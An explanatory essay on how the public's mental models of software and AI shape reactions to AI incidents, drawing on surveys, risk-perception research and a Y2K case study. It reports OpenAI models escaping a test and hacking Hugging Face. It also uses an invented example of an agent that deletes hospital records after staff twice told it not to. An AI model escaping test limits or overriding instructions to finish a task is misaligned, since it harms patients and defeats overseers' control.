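# How public understanding of software and AI shapes reactions to AI incidents

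## The claim and the background it needs

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone, leaks private data or escapes the limits its makers set, most of the people who judge the event, including newspaper readers and most legislators, have never written a program or trained an AI model. People who work on AI often claim that this ignorance distorts the response. They say the public understands little about software, gets a misleading idea of programmers from films and television, and so overreacts to some incidents and underreacts to others.

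It is easy to find complaints that people overreact to AI incidents, and complaints that they underreact. In 2017 Facebook announced that its experimental chatbots had drifted into a clipped language of their own, which the company considered useless because people could not follow it. In VentureBeat's *A lesson from the overreaction to the Facebook AI controversy*, a journalist called this "a fairly predictable programmatic problem" and noted that it still became the most widely covered story for about a week. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* then made the opposite complaint, that few people were ready to acknowledge the implications.

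Spelled out, the claim is a chain of five premises:

1. The public, lawmakers included, knows little about how software and AI work.
2. People fill the gap with simple pictures, some of which come from fiction.
3. Those pictures decide how people read an incident: what went wrong, who caused it, whether it could happen again.
4. That reading changes how much regulation people want, and what kind.
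5. The result departs from what the incident warrants.

Someone could accept that the public is ignorant and full of film clichés and still reject the conclusion. A person who believes that programmers type out every chatbot answer by hand might want strict rules for AI companies simply because they distrust the companies, in which case the misconception would not affect their opinion.

### Written programs and trained models

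A conventional program is a list of instructions that people wrote. The computer carries them out in order, and everything the program does results from one of those instructions.

Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, but its system refunds a coat bought 45 days earlier. If a conventional program handles refunds, it contains a line like "if 300 days or fewer have passed, approve" because a programmer typed one zero too many. An engineer can enter the coat's details again, follow the program to that line, delete the extra zero and rerun the case. The program now refuses every return after day 30, and the engineer knows this without testing each one because the same line governs them all.

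Suppose the shop uses a chatbot that runs on a trained model, meaning an AI system whose behaviour comes from fitting numbers to data and feedback. Its developers started with a huge set of random numbers and a fairly short program that combines those numbers with a piece of text to guess the next word. A training procedure compared each guess with the word that came next, then adjusted the numbers to make the right word slightly more likely. It repeated this across an enormous amount of text. FineWeb, one popular collection, holds about 11.25 trillion words, which would take a person over 85,000 years to read, according to *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Further training adjusted the numbers to favour answers that human raters or automatic checks scored highly.

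The shop has told this chatbot, in plain English, about the 30-day limit, but the chatbot refunds the coat anyway, in a conversation where the customer mentioned a funeral. To find out whether the funeral mattered, the engineer can check the code that runs the model, but that code only does arithmetic on the model's numbers, and it is working as intended. The engineer can also print out every number, but none is labelled and no single one contains the refund rule.

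Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives part of the reason in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Anthropic's researchers looked at individual neurons (the small units of calculation inside a model) and found that most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. This lets a model store more concepts than it has neurons, but it also makes the model very hard to understand. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that developers are "sort of growing" a model and have much less ability to design its specific behaviours than programmers of traditional software do.

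To fix the problem with the coat, the shop can reword the model's instructions, or have the developers train it further on examples of polite refusals, and then test a thousand conversations. Even if all thousand go well, some other phrasing may still bring the fault back, so, as the LessWrong essay points out, nobody can confirm that a "fixed" bug in a trained model has gone for good.

That contrast is somewhat too sharp. The essay acknowledges that its description of ordinary software doesn't fit large distributed systems, where faults can also be very hard to trace. The shop could also put a conventional program between the chatbot and the till to block any payment after day 30. This works well when someone can write the limit down as a rule, but badly for a limit such as never helping a user commit a crime, because no one can list in advance all the requests that would count.

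Researchers do understand some of what happens inside trained models. Their field, called interpretability, has identified patterns of activity that match recognisable concepts. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million of them in one mid-sized commercial model, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more. The company could also trace some short chains of reasoning. When someone asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the pattern for Dallas activated one for Texas, which together with "capital" activated Austin. Amodei expected these methods to become a reliable way of diagnosing faults within five to ten years. As of September 2026, they were not yet reliable enough. According to Axios, the laboratories still tested behaviour by giving a model a task and watching what it did, and Evan Hubinger, who leads stress-testing of Anthropic's models,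 wrote that such auditing was "starting to get really hard".

A person who pictures AI as a written program will therefore ask questions that have no good answer, such as who wrote the faulty line and whether the company has corrected it. Commentators picture AI this way too. *When You Talk to Your Pet Brick, Does It Talk Back?*, published by the foreign-policy think tank CEPA, insists that an AI system is "still ultimately carrying out human instructions" and suggests that talk of rogue AI lets coders avoid responsibility. The worry about responsibility is fair, because people choose the training data and the feedback, and they decide when to release a model and what to connect it to. But a developer can make all of those choices without instructing the model to do what it did.

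Psychologists use the term mental model for the working picture a person uses to explain and predict how something behaves. One such picture of AI is a program that someone wrote. Another, familiar from science fiction, is a machine with a will of its own. Someone with the first picture may hear about a serious failure and assume that a patch will fix it, while someone with the second may hear about chatbots repeating words to each other and see the start of a revolt. Because different misconceptions can lead to such different reactions, the claim is hard to test. A critic can always find a misconception to explain a reaction after the fact. A fair test has to establish which picture people hold before it looks at how they respond.

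People also don't fully agree about what the public fails to understand. According to the LessWrong essay, people rightly believe that bugs in ordinary software can do great harm and that engineers can fix them, but they go wrong when they apply these beliefs to AI. One commenter on the essay thought a bigger obstacle was a vague but strong conviction that humans will always be in charge. Another, with little technical background, wrote that most people they knew had almost no idea how computing works. If so, teaching people how trained models differ from programs would address a misconception that many of them don't have.

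### AI incidents and agents

For a study of public reactions, an AI incident is best defined as an event in which an AI system causes harm, nearly causes harm, or acts outside the limits set for it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses a narrower official definition, given in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). It counts an event as an incident only if the event leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, includes both harms and near harms.

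Which events count as AI incidents depends on the definition. A model that escapes a test environment and damages nothing would be a hazard, not an incident, in the OECD's terms, yet it may make more headlines than a biased hiring tool that has quietly rejected applicants for a year. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes a surge in harmful incidents in recent years and attributes it to wider use of AI.

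Many of the newer incidents involve agents, which are AI models set to pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). The shop's chatbot becomes an agent once it can look up the order, issue the refund and email the customer without waiting for staff. Unlike a wrong answer from an ordinary chatbot, an agent's mistake can have effects without a person acting on it. Long tasks add to the risk. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of one long-running model, the company's staff saw failures that their earlier tests had missed, and they paused access while they built new tests and monitoring.

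Many agents write out their reasoning in ordinary language as they work, which gives investigators a kind of evidence that a simple program does not leave. This reasoning can be very informative, but it is more text from the same model and may not match the calculation that produced the action. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers look for such mismatches.

### The deficit model

The claim about AI resembles an older idea in the study of science communication. The "deficit model" is the view that when the public disagrees with experts, it is because people lack the facts, and that more information would bring them to agree. Few people have ever applied the label to themselves. Nerlich (2013) explains that social scientists coined it to criticise a view they considered naive.

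*What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?* (Bauer, Allum and Miller, 2007) traces the idea through several decades of work on the public understanding of science (PUS). From the 1960s, researchers gave people quizzes with true-or-false items such as "electrons are smaller than atoms", and treated low scores as a problem for schools. From the mid-1980s, the worry shifted from knowledge to attitudes. Scientific institutions feared that the public was turning against science, and many assumed that better-informed people would like it more, which the paper sums up as "the more you know, the more you love it".

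The surveys gave it only weak support. People who knew more science tended to view science slightly more favourably, but on controversial subjects the correlation shrank or vanished, and well-informed people differed from one another more than poorly informed people did. Knowledge seems to make attitudes firmer, whether they are favourable or unfavourable.

The standard objection to the deficit model is that values and trust matter more than facts. Two people can know the same things about a nuclear plant and disagree about building it, because one of them minds a small chance of catastrophe more, or remembers officials giving false assurances. The sociologist Brian Wynne added that the model reinforces itself. Scientists who regard the public as deficient do not trust it, the public distrusts them in return, and the next survey then seems to confirm that the public is the problem.

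Some researchers think the objection has since become a slogan. The results of *Science in Society*, a 2004 re-evaluation, pointed to knowledge as a clearly important influence on attitudes, though in a less simple way than the deficit model supposes. Besley and Yeo, in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think*, point out that the weak correlation is only between textbook science knowledge and pro-science attitudes. Information about risks and benefits, or about whether the people in charge deserve trust, can change beliefs and feelings, and often goes along with changes in behaviour.

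That distinction helps the claim about AI, because knowing that a retrained AI model may fail again is closer to information about a risk than to a quiz fact about electrons. The poor record of textbook knowledge is therefore only weak evidence against the claim. Unlike the classic deficit model, the claim predicts complacency as well as hostility. But it cannot assume, as the deficit model could, that experts have the answer. Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and developers often cannot explain why an AI model failed in a particular case.

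The point about trust applies even more strongly to AI. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 poll in which 82% of US voters agreed that technology executives cannot be trusted to regulate their own industry. In another 2023 poll, 68% of UK adults had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Neither opinion depends on beliefs about how a model works, so a course on machine learning might not change either.

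### Which premises have direct evidence

Public ignorance of how AI works is the best-documented part of the chain. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) describes a survey in which a third of respondents thought that programmers had written down rules for how an AI system should write. Even so, the evidence is thinner than the number of polls suggests. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that few surveys test what people know and that most ask them to rate their own knowledge.

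The same review describes a study in which people who thought entertainment media portrayed AI realistically were more likely to see AI as a potential companion or an apocalyptic robot. This is direct evidence of a link between how people judge fiction and how they see AI, but either could influence the other, because someone who already fears robots may find robot films more convincing. Much of the evidence for fiction's influence comes from research on other subjects, including medicine and computer security.

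In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), US participants responded to scenarios based on real incidents. They readily noticed faults visible in a system's output but often missed those that began with the developers' choices about data and design. This fits the idea that people don't understand how AI systems are trained, but it does not show that they would have judged the incidents differently if they had.

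The claim that reading about an AI incident leads people to want regulation is mostly inferred. Several studies compare people's knowledge of AI with their support for rules, but they leave out the incident, and the review for the Centre for the Governance of AI listed the effect of AI harms on public attitudes among its open questions. The record is longer for other technologies, and media coverage of nuclear power and biotechnology has often moved together with public opinion. It is uncertain how far this pattern applies to AI. After a reactor accident, engineers usually explain which part failed, and the public can then decide whether the repair is good enough, but an AI incident may never be explained in this way.

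A survey alone cannot settle the last premise, because calling a reaction excessive or inadequate requires an independent measure of what the incident warranted. A poll can count the people who want a ban after an incident, for example, but it cannot establish that they are too many. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors Americans use for AI, explains how error in either direction does harm. Too much trust can hide harms that AI systems already do, while misplaced fear can draw attention away from those harms towards speculative ones.

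## How to tell whether a reaction is too strong or too weak

A reaction to an AI incident is too strong if beliefs, emotions or policy change more than the incident's harm and evidential weight warrant, and too weak if they change less. Evidential weight is how much the incident should change a reasonable person's view of AI systems, which may be a lot even when nobody was hurt.

A misdirected reaction is about the right size but is directed at the wrong cause or party. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes a similar case from 1984, when Americans were very worried about chemicals in food and groundwater. In assessing the fumigant ethylene dibromide, the Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on food and water, although it knew that leaded petrol also put significant amounts of the chemical into the air. The public therefore heard about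 cancer risks from food and water but not from the air.

Other cases are harder to classify. Opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops rose sharply in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list by the research group AI Impacts of events that activists used to argue for new policies, links the rise to mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which had much to do with GM crops. But someone who concluded from mad cow disease that food-safety officials could miss a serious danger had some reason to trust them less about GM crops too.

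A reaction to an AI incident can be wrong in its beliefs, emotions or policy demands without being wrong in all three. After a chatbot gives one patient dangerous advice, a nurse might judge correctly that such advice is rare, lie awake over it anyway, and ask only for a warning label. In *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) found a similar difference between belief and emotion when they reanalysed a well-known set of hazard ratings. People rated hazards with more expected deaths as riskier, but not as more dreaded. A poll that asks people how worried they are about AI is therefore a poor guide to how likely they think a disaster is.

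### Harm and signal value

The dread ratings came from research by the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues, who asked people to score many hazards on a range of qualities. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reports that most of these qualities fell into two groups. The first, dread, covered how uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly a hazard seemed. The second, unfamiliarity, covered whether it was new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show its effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, while experts' risk ratings matched expected deaths more closely.

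People care about unfamiliarity partly because an accident can be a clue to what will happen next. Slovic called this an event's signal value. Kasperson and colleagues compare a train wreck that kills many people with a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory. The wreck may cause little stir beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they understand trains. The small accident may alarm a whole country, as Three Mile Island did in 1979, if people take it to mean that nobody fully understands or controls the technology and that worse is likely.

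A low injury count does not prove that people over-reacted to an incident, because their alarm may still be reasonable. Suppose an agent escapes from a test environment and damages nothing. If its developers had thought escape was impossible, they now have reason to doubt every other test they ran in that environment.

Kasperson and colleagues use "signal value" for what people take an event to mean, but people can misread an event. To judge whether a reaction is in proportion, we have to use the term for what the incident actually reveals about future risk. A wrong mental model could do damage by making people's interpretation differ from what the incident reveals.

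### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A newspaper reader sees a headline about an agent that deleted patient records at a hospital. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the failure reflects a general property of AI models and an 80% chance that it was a one-off mistake at this hospital. She then reads that staff had twice told the agent to leave the records alone, and that it deleted them because that was the quickest way to finish its task.

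How much she should change her mind depends on how much more likely these details are under the general explanation than under the one-off explanation. Suppose they are 4 times as likely, appearing in 40% of stories that come from a general property and 10% of stories that come from one-off mistakes. Out of 100 such headlines, she expects 20 to come from a general property and 80 from one-off mistakes, so the details would appear in 8 stories in each group. Half of the stories with these details would then come from a general property, so her estimate should rise from 20% to 50%.

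The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by the ratio of 4 gives odds of 4 to 4, which is a 50% chance.

A second reader also starts at 20%, but he thinks software only does what someone tells it to. He takes the details to mean that somebody typed a bad instruction, which could happen under either explanation, so he treats the ratio as 1 and stays at 20%. A third reader, who also starts at 20%, thinks the AI has awakened and is defying its owners. She treats the ratio as 50, so her odds become 50 to 4, or about 93%. If the right ratio is 4, the second reader has under-reacted and the third has over-reacted, because both misunderstand how AI models work.

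These errors in belief may or may not lead to errors in policy. Suppose a safeguard would save hospitals £10 million if the problem is general and nothing if it is not. The expected saving is £2 million for the reader who sees a 20% chance that the problem is general, £5 million for the reader at 50% and £9.3 million for the reader at 93%. If the safeguard costs £1 million, all three should want it. If it costs £3 million, the reader at 20% will turn down something worth buying, and if it costs £7 million, the reader at 93% will pay too much. A survey could find that people with very different pictures of AI support the same rule because it is cheap.

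A poll taken only after an incident also doesn't show what people believed before it. Someone who is 93% confident afterward may have been 76% confident before and applied the correct likelihood ratio of 4.

### How a reaction grows or shrinks

Few people learn about an AI incident directly. In Kasperson and colleagues' account of the social amplification of risk, news of an event passes through "stations" such as scientists, government agencies, journalists, activists and friends. Each station selects some of the news, interprets it and passes it on, which can make the danger seem larger or smaller. Heavy coverage, open disputes between experts and dramatic details tend to make it seem larger.

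The reaction can also harm people who had no part in the original event. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival French producers were pleased at first. Then worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than 25%.

Public reaction can also be too weak. Kasperson and colleagues mention indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious, well-documented hazards that attracted little public concern. A biased hiring tool could escape notice in the same way.

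This framework describes how reactions grow or shrink, but it doesn't identify which are excessive. On this view, nobody can separate "true" risk from socially "distorted" risk, because lost trust and lost business are real consequences too. Those losses do count toward the total harm from an incident, but they can't justify the reaction that caused them.

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, are more willing to say that the public has made a mistake. They start from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. An availability cascade begins when an event leads some people to voice a fear. Others who know little about the matter adopt the fear because they assume that other people know more. Still others go along in public to avoid disapproval, whatever they privately think. The talk makes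 the danger come to mind more easily, so it seems more likely, and more people voice the fear. Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs".

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a disused canal where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. In 1978, after the canal had overflowed, local newspapers reported residents' fears of illness. Lois Gibbs, a resident, organised her neighbours and kept the story in the national news. Anyone who questioned the evidence risked being accused of joining a cover-up. The authorities moved more than 900 families, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites, at a planned cost of $1.6 billion over five years. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. Follow-up studies by the state health department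 found no abnormal health trends among residents, and Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has shown the contamination put anyone at significant risk.

Even if Kuran and Sunstein's account is right, the law wasn't necessarily an over-reaction. The EPA had been drafting a law on abandoned waste before Love Canal made the news, and whether the country needed one depended on the state of its other dumps. Kuran and Sunstein also accept that cascades can do good by drawing attention to long-ignored problems.

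A cascade could make people overestimate the danger from AI even if they have no misconceptions about AI. Suppose the first reader in the hospital example sees three articles about the same deletion and counts each as a new incident. She multiplies her odds by 4 three times and reaches 64 to 4, or 94%, slightly above the reader who saw an awakened mind. The two would give almost the same answer in a poll. A lesson on how developers train models might lower the estimate of the reader who saw an awakened mind, but it wouldn't correct the first reader's triple counting.

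### Probability neglect

The availability heuristic distorts people's estimates of how likely a bad outcome is. Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002) describes a different problem, in which people's emotions are so strong that they hardly consider that likelihood when deciding what to do.

The clearest evidence Sunstein cites is an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of getting a painful but harmless electric shock. For the $20 loss, the median payment was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%, close to the expected loss. For the shock, the median was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%, which suggests that people cared a great deal about avoiding the shock but gave little weight to its probability.

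The evidence is less clear for the kinds of risks that governments regulate. Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times higher, the average payment rose from $71 to $194 if he described the cancer plainly, and from $133 to $241 if he described it in gruesome terms. The smaller percentage rise with the gruesome description fits his theory, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes a later experiment in which a tenfold change in risk did not change the amount people would pay to avoid a vividly described cancer.

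Emotion and behaviour can also diverge. In another study Sunstein reports, people offered less for risky investments when losses were more likely, but their worry hardly changed. Similarly, people could remain afraid after an AI incident but still make sensible decisions, and a survey of their feelings would not show this.

Probability neglect can also cause under-reaction. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. They seem to have treated the number as zero, although the risk adds up over a lifetime of driving. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein suggests that vivid reminders of what can go wrong may cure this kind of indifference.

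Sunstein makes an exception for risks whose probability nobody can reasonably estimate, where focusing on the worst case may be sensible. Some experts think AI catastrophe is such a risk, and someone who ignores its odds may be doing so because there are no reliable odds.

### When experts disagree about the ratio

The main objection to this approach is that nobody can look up the right ratio. One expert reading about the hospital might blame careless setup and choose a ratio of 1.5, while another who has seen similar behaviour in many tests might choose 10. From a starting point of 20%, the first ratio leads to about 27% and the second to about 71%. A commentator who calls an estimate of 60% hysterical is assuming a low ratio, as the first expert does, perhaps without realising it.

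Researchers had a similar argument about risk in general. In a 2001 draft of *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein concluded that sensible policy will follow "statistical evidence, not ordinary people". *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) criticised his later proposal to give more power over risk to experts shielded from politics. *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006) argues that cultural values shape how both experts and the public judge risk, and that a democracy cannot simply dismiss the public's view as faulty reasoning. On this view, statistics cannot show that a voter is wrong to fear a technology controlled by a few companies.

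Some errors are clear no matter which expert is right. When an AI system deletes records, it is wrong to assume that a programmer must have typed an instruction to delete them, or that the developer can rule out a repeat by correcting one line of code. It is also wrong to count three articles about one deletion as three incidents. Claims that the system is conscious are harder to refute, because philosophers disagree about what consciousness requires, but a deletion is weak evidence of consciousness when a model with no awareness could do the same thing.

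Showing that someone relied on a false belief does not show that their reaction was the wrong size, because they might have reached a reasonable estimate by luck. An engineer could also defend a ratio of 1 if they had found a setup error that would make any agent delete the records. To call a reaction too strong or too weak, a critic needs to find the error and also show that the reaction falls outside the range that informed people defend. In the hospital example, that range is 27% to 71%, so 20% and 93% fall outside it, but 60% does not.

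### The Year 2000 problem

A reaction can be difficult to judge even decades later, when the outcome is known and the fault was an ordinary one in conventional programs. In the late 1990s, many people feared that computers all over the world would fail on 1 January 2000, a danger known as Y2K. Early programmers had often written years with two digits to save storage space, so a computer might read "00" as 1900.

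*Y2K Aftermath* (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 2000) put US spending on preparations at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) cites estimates of A$12 billion for Australia, which Quiggin suspects is too high, and as much as US$500 billion worldwide.

Hundreds of failures followed, nearly all small. The committee listed late Medicare payments, duplicate credit card charges, faults in some emergency telephone services, an outage at Hong Kong's futures exchange and reduced performance from a spy satellite system. Engineers fixed most of the problems quickly. The full number is probably unknowable because companies and governments had no reason to publicise faults they had already fixed.

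New Year 2000 may have been quiet because the Y2K repairs worked or because most of them were unnecessary. The best way to tell which is to look at places that did little. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the problem was. Italy had no serious trouble, and most small businesses and schools that had not prepared had none either. Quiggin concludes that organisations should have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed the rest if they failed.

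The committee had expected more trouble abroad and gave several explanations for why there was less. Countries that started late had learned from those that started early, and may have done more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. Many organisations set their computers' clocks back, and others had extra staff ready to run things by hand. Quiggin replies that if every device needed checking, as the warnings had claimed, the late starters could not have caught up so fast. He adds that if late, cheap repairs were good enough, Australia could have relied on them too. His argument seems stronger than the committee's for small businesses and ordinary office systems, but it is weaker for banks or air traffic control, because even the less prepared countries concentrated on their critical systems.

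Hindsight also makes reactions hard to judge, because a fair judgement has to use what people knew at the time. Programmers could at least find the date fields in programs. The chips built into machinery were a larger uncertainty. There were some 50 billion of them, according to The New York Review of Books, and it was almost impossible to work out how many would cause trouble. In February 1999 the same Senate Special Committee wrote that it could not predict what would happen because "the data simply does not exist". Forecasts at around that time were that 2–3% of embedded chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

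Whether the reaction to Y2K was too strong may depend on the date. Expecting serious failures was defensible in 1998, but Quiggin argues that it no longer was by mid-1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, because many organisations' financial years and forward planning already ran into 2000. That implied about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999, so when 1999 brought none in critical systems, the best forecast for 2000 was also none. Spending continued anyway, which on this reading was an over-reaction.

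Quiggin blames incentives more than public ignorance. Managers who argued for waiting would get little credit if nothing happened and a lot of blame if something did, while paying for every repair was safe because a quiet New Year would look like success. Some experts resisted the alarm. The Canberra Times, in *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, reports that the Australian Treasury considered lost business and consumer confidence the greatest immediate threat. Italy fits poorly with the claim that ignorance leads to bad reactions, because most of its public had never heard of Y2K and went along with a modest response that turned out well.

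The two sides still disagree about the Y2K repairs. Quiggin writes in *Y2K*, 25 years later, that people who worked on the repairs still consider them a great success, and that almost no serious peer-reviewed research has examined whether they were worth the cost. People also used the quiet New Year in arguments about other dangers. Quiggin (2009) recalls in *An echo of Y2K* that self-described climate sceptics had mostly gone along with the preparations, but began citing Y2K as a false alarm within weeks of the date change.

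## What people think software and chatbots do

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a chatbot is doing when it answers a question. Of these, 45% chose the answer that it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person in the background writes each answer. The other 28% chose the answer usually treated as correct, that the chatbot guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. *How do people think AI works?* reports these figures from an analysis of the survey's public dataset.

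Most people knew what chatbots are for, with 86% saying they are used to write text and answer questions. Asked separately how AI systems learn to write, 39% said that the system read huge amounts of text, 33% that programmers wrote down rules, and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Someone might know that a model learned from a great many books and still think that it stores them all and looks up the right page on request.

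Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct the belief that they answer from a database. Among regular users, 27% chose word prediction and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. Frequent users did better on how AI systems learn to write. But 49% of users and 52% of non-users knew the meaning of "hallucinations", the usual term for false statements that a chatbot makes up. That gap is too small to mean much, since the margin of error was 3.2 points for the full sample and must be larger for subgroups.

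It isn't surprising that using chatbots teaches people so little about how they work. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chat window presents a reply as finished text and hides the process that produced it. Many people also use chatbots for the same jobs as a search engine. In a survey by Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre at Elon University, 68% of the 239 US chatbot users who were asked said they used chatbots to find facts quickly, "like a search engine".

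### How many of the answers were guesses

The four answers about what a chatbot is doing add up to 100%, so the pollsters apparently didn't offer "not sure" as an option. People who had never thought about it had to pick something, and some of the 45% who chose the database answer may not actually think of a chatbot that way.

Sidoti and Vogels (2023), in *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech*, asked 5,101 US adults how models such as ChatGPT come up with answers, and told them to select "not sure" if they didn't know, which 53% did. Another 32% correctly chose word patterns learned from text, 9% thought the model searches the internet and summarises the top results, 4% chose a prewritten response and 3% chose random sentences built from keywords in the question. About two-thirds of those who chose an explanation were right.

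The Searchlight figures limit how many respondents could have been guessing. Random guesses among the four answers would have added equally to each, and only 6% chose the human writer, so guessing can have added at most 6 points to the database answer. At least 39% therefore chose the database for some other reason. Guessers may instead have ruled out the human writer as absurd and picked at random among the other three answers. Since 21% chose the script, they can have added at most 21 points to each, leaving at least 24% for the database and as little as 7% for word prediction, the right answer. Even in that extreme case, the database was far more popular than word prediction among those who weren't guessing.

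Wording probably explains part of the difference between the surveys. The correct option in 2023 was long and sounded technical, while the 2025 version described the chatbot as "guessing", which may have sounded too careless to be true.

A guess in a survey is still some evidence, because people who read about an AI incident also have to come up with an explanation on the spot, and may well choose the same one that seemed plausible in the survey. But a guess is easier to change than a settled belief. If half the public has no clear idea of how chatbots work, the first clear explanation people hear after an incident could influence them more than anything they believed before it.

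Neither survey sampled lawmakers, and the results make it hard to predict how they would answer, because many are both college graduates and well past middle age. In the 2023 survey, 49% of college graduates answered correctly, compared with 17% of people with no education beyond high school. But only 15% of people aged 65 or over answered correctly, compared with 45% of those under 30.

There is also little evidence from other countries to compare with the American figures. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 about their use of chatbots, trust in them and attitudes to them, but not about how chatbots work. Between 63% and 70% trusted chatbots at least somewhat for accurate information on subjects such as health, elections and the law. They could trust chatbots because they picture a database of checked facts, or because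 they have found the answers useful.

Interviews show people's reasoning in more detail, but they cover too few people to give percentages. *Where Information Comes From*, by CNTI, a research organisation that studies news and technology, reports on interviews with regular chatbot users in the US and India. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library". Most interviewees took a list of cited sources as proof that an answer was accurate and rarely opened the links.

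According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 48% of US adults had heard a lot about AI by February 2026, up from 26% in 2022. Asked which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and only 3% search engines. So people distinguish chatbots from search engines by name, even if many imagine that the two work in much the same way.

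### What each mental model implies when something goes wrong

The survey answers suggest that people picture a chatbot as a database of facts, a script of prewritten replies, or a set of rules that programmers wrote. Neither survey included a mind among its options, so anyone who pictures AI as a thinking being had to choose something else.

The table shows what someone with each mental model would probably conclude about two failures. In one, a chatbot states a false drug dose. In the other, the agent from the earlier hospital example deletes patient records after staff told it to leave them alone. The last row gives the trained model for comparison. These conclusions are deductions, not survey findings.

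| Mental model | Why the dose was wrong | Why the records disappeared | What should fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Somebody stored a wrong figure | No obvious reason; perhaps a person did it | Correct the entry |
| Script | Somebody wrote a bad reply | A step in the script was wrong | Rewrite that part |
| Programmer's rules | A rule contains a mistake | A rule allowed deletion | Correct the rule, once |
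| Mind | It lied or was careless | It chose to disobey | Restrain it or shut it down |
| Trained model | Learned patterns produced a plausible but false number | Training favoured finishing the task, and the instruction didn't outweigh that | Retrain, limit its access and keep testing, because it may happen again |

People who picture AI as a database, a script or a set of rules see a failure as a single mistake that the company can correct. They will tend to under-react, like the reader in the hospital example who assumed that someone had typed a bad instruction.

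The same mental models can also make people too angry. If a chatbot insults a grieving customer, someone who thinks chatbots follow a script will assume that an employee wrote the insult and a manager approved it. The company may well deserve blame for releasing the chatbot without enough testing, but that is a different offence from approving the insult.

Another weakness of the database model is that it can explain a wrong answer but not easily an action, because a database doesn't delete things on its own. People who are comfortable with the model when they look up recipes may need another explanation when they read about an agent, and an obvious one is that the agent has a mind.

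*How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?* (Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, 2025) is based on people's own accounts of nonsensical output from ChatGPT. The chatbot had seemed soothing and polite, but some people came to see it as an obscure "alien", and others as a human-like being that might be hostile to humanity. According to the summary in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), people with a background in computer science or long experience of language models treated the nonsense as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord, and some came away with a general fear of AI.

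This is some of the most direct evidence for the claim's third premise, that a person's mental model affects how they interpret a failure. The evidence is modest because the study was qualitative, nobody had been harmed, and people who know computer science differ from novices in many ways besides their mental model of AI.

### Belief in a mind

Estimates of how many people think chatbots have minds vary widely with the survey question. In a study published in 2024, the psychologist Clara Colombatto and the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming asked 300 US adults about ChatGPT, and about two-thirds said there was at least some possibility that it has conscious experience. Futurism reported that two-thirds believed ChatGPT is conscious, a much stronger claim. The two-thirds includes people who think the chance is small but don't rule it out, and it would include many philosophers.

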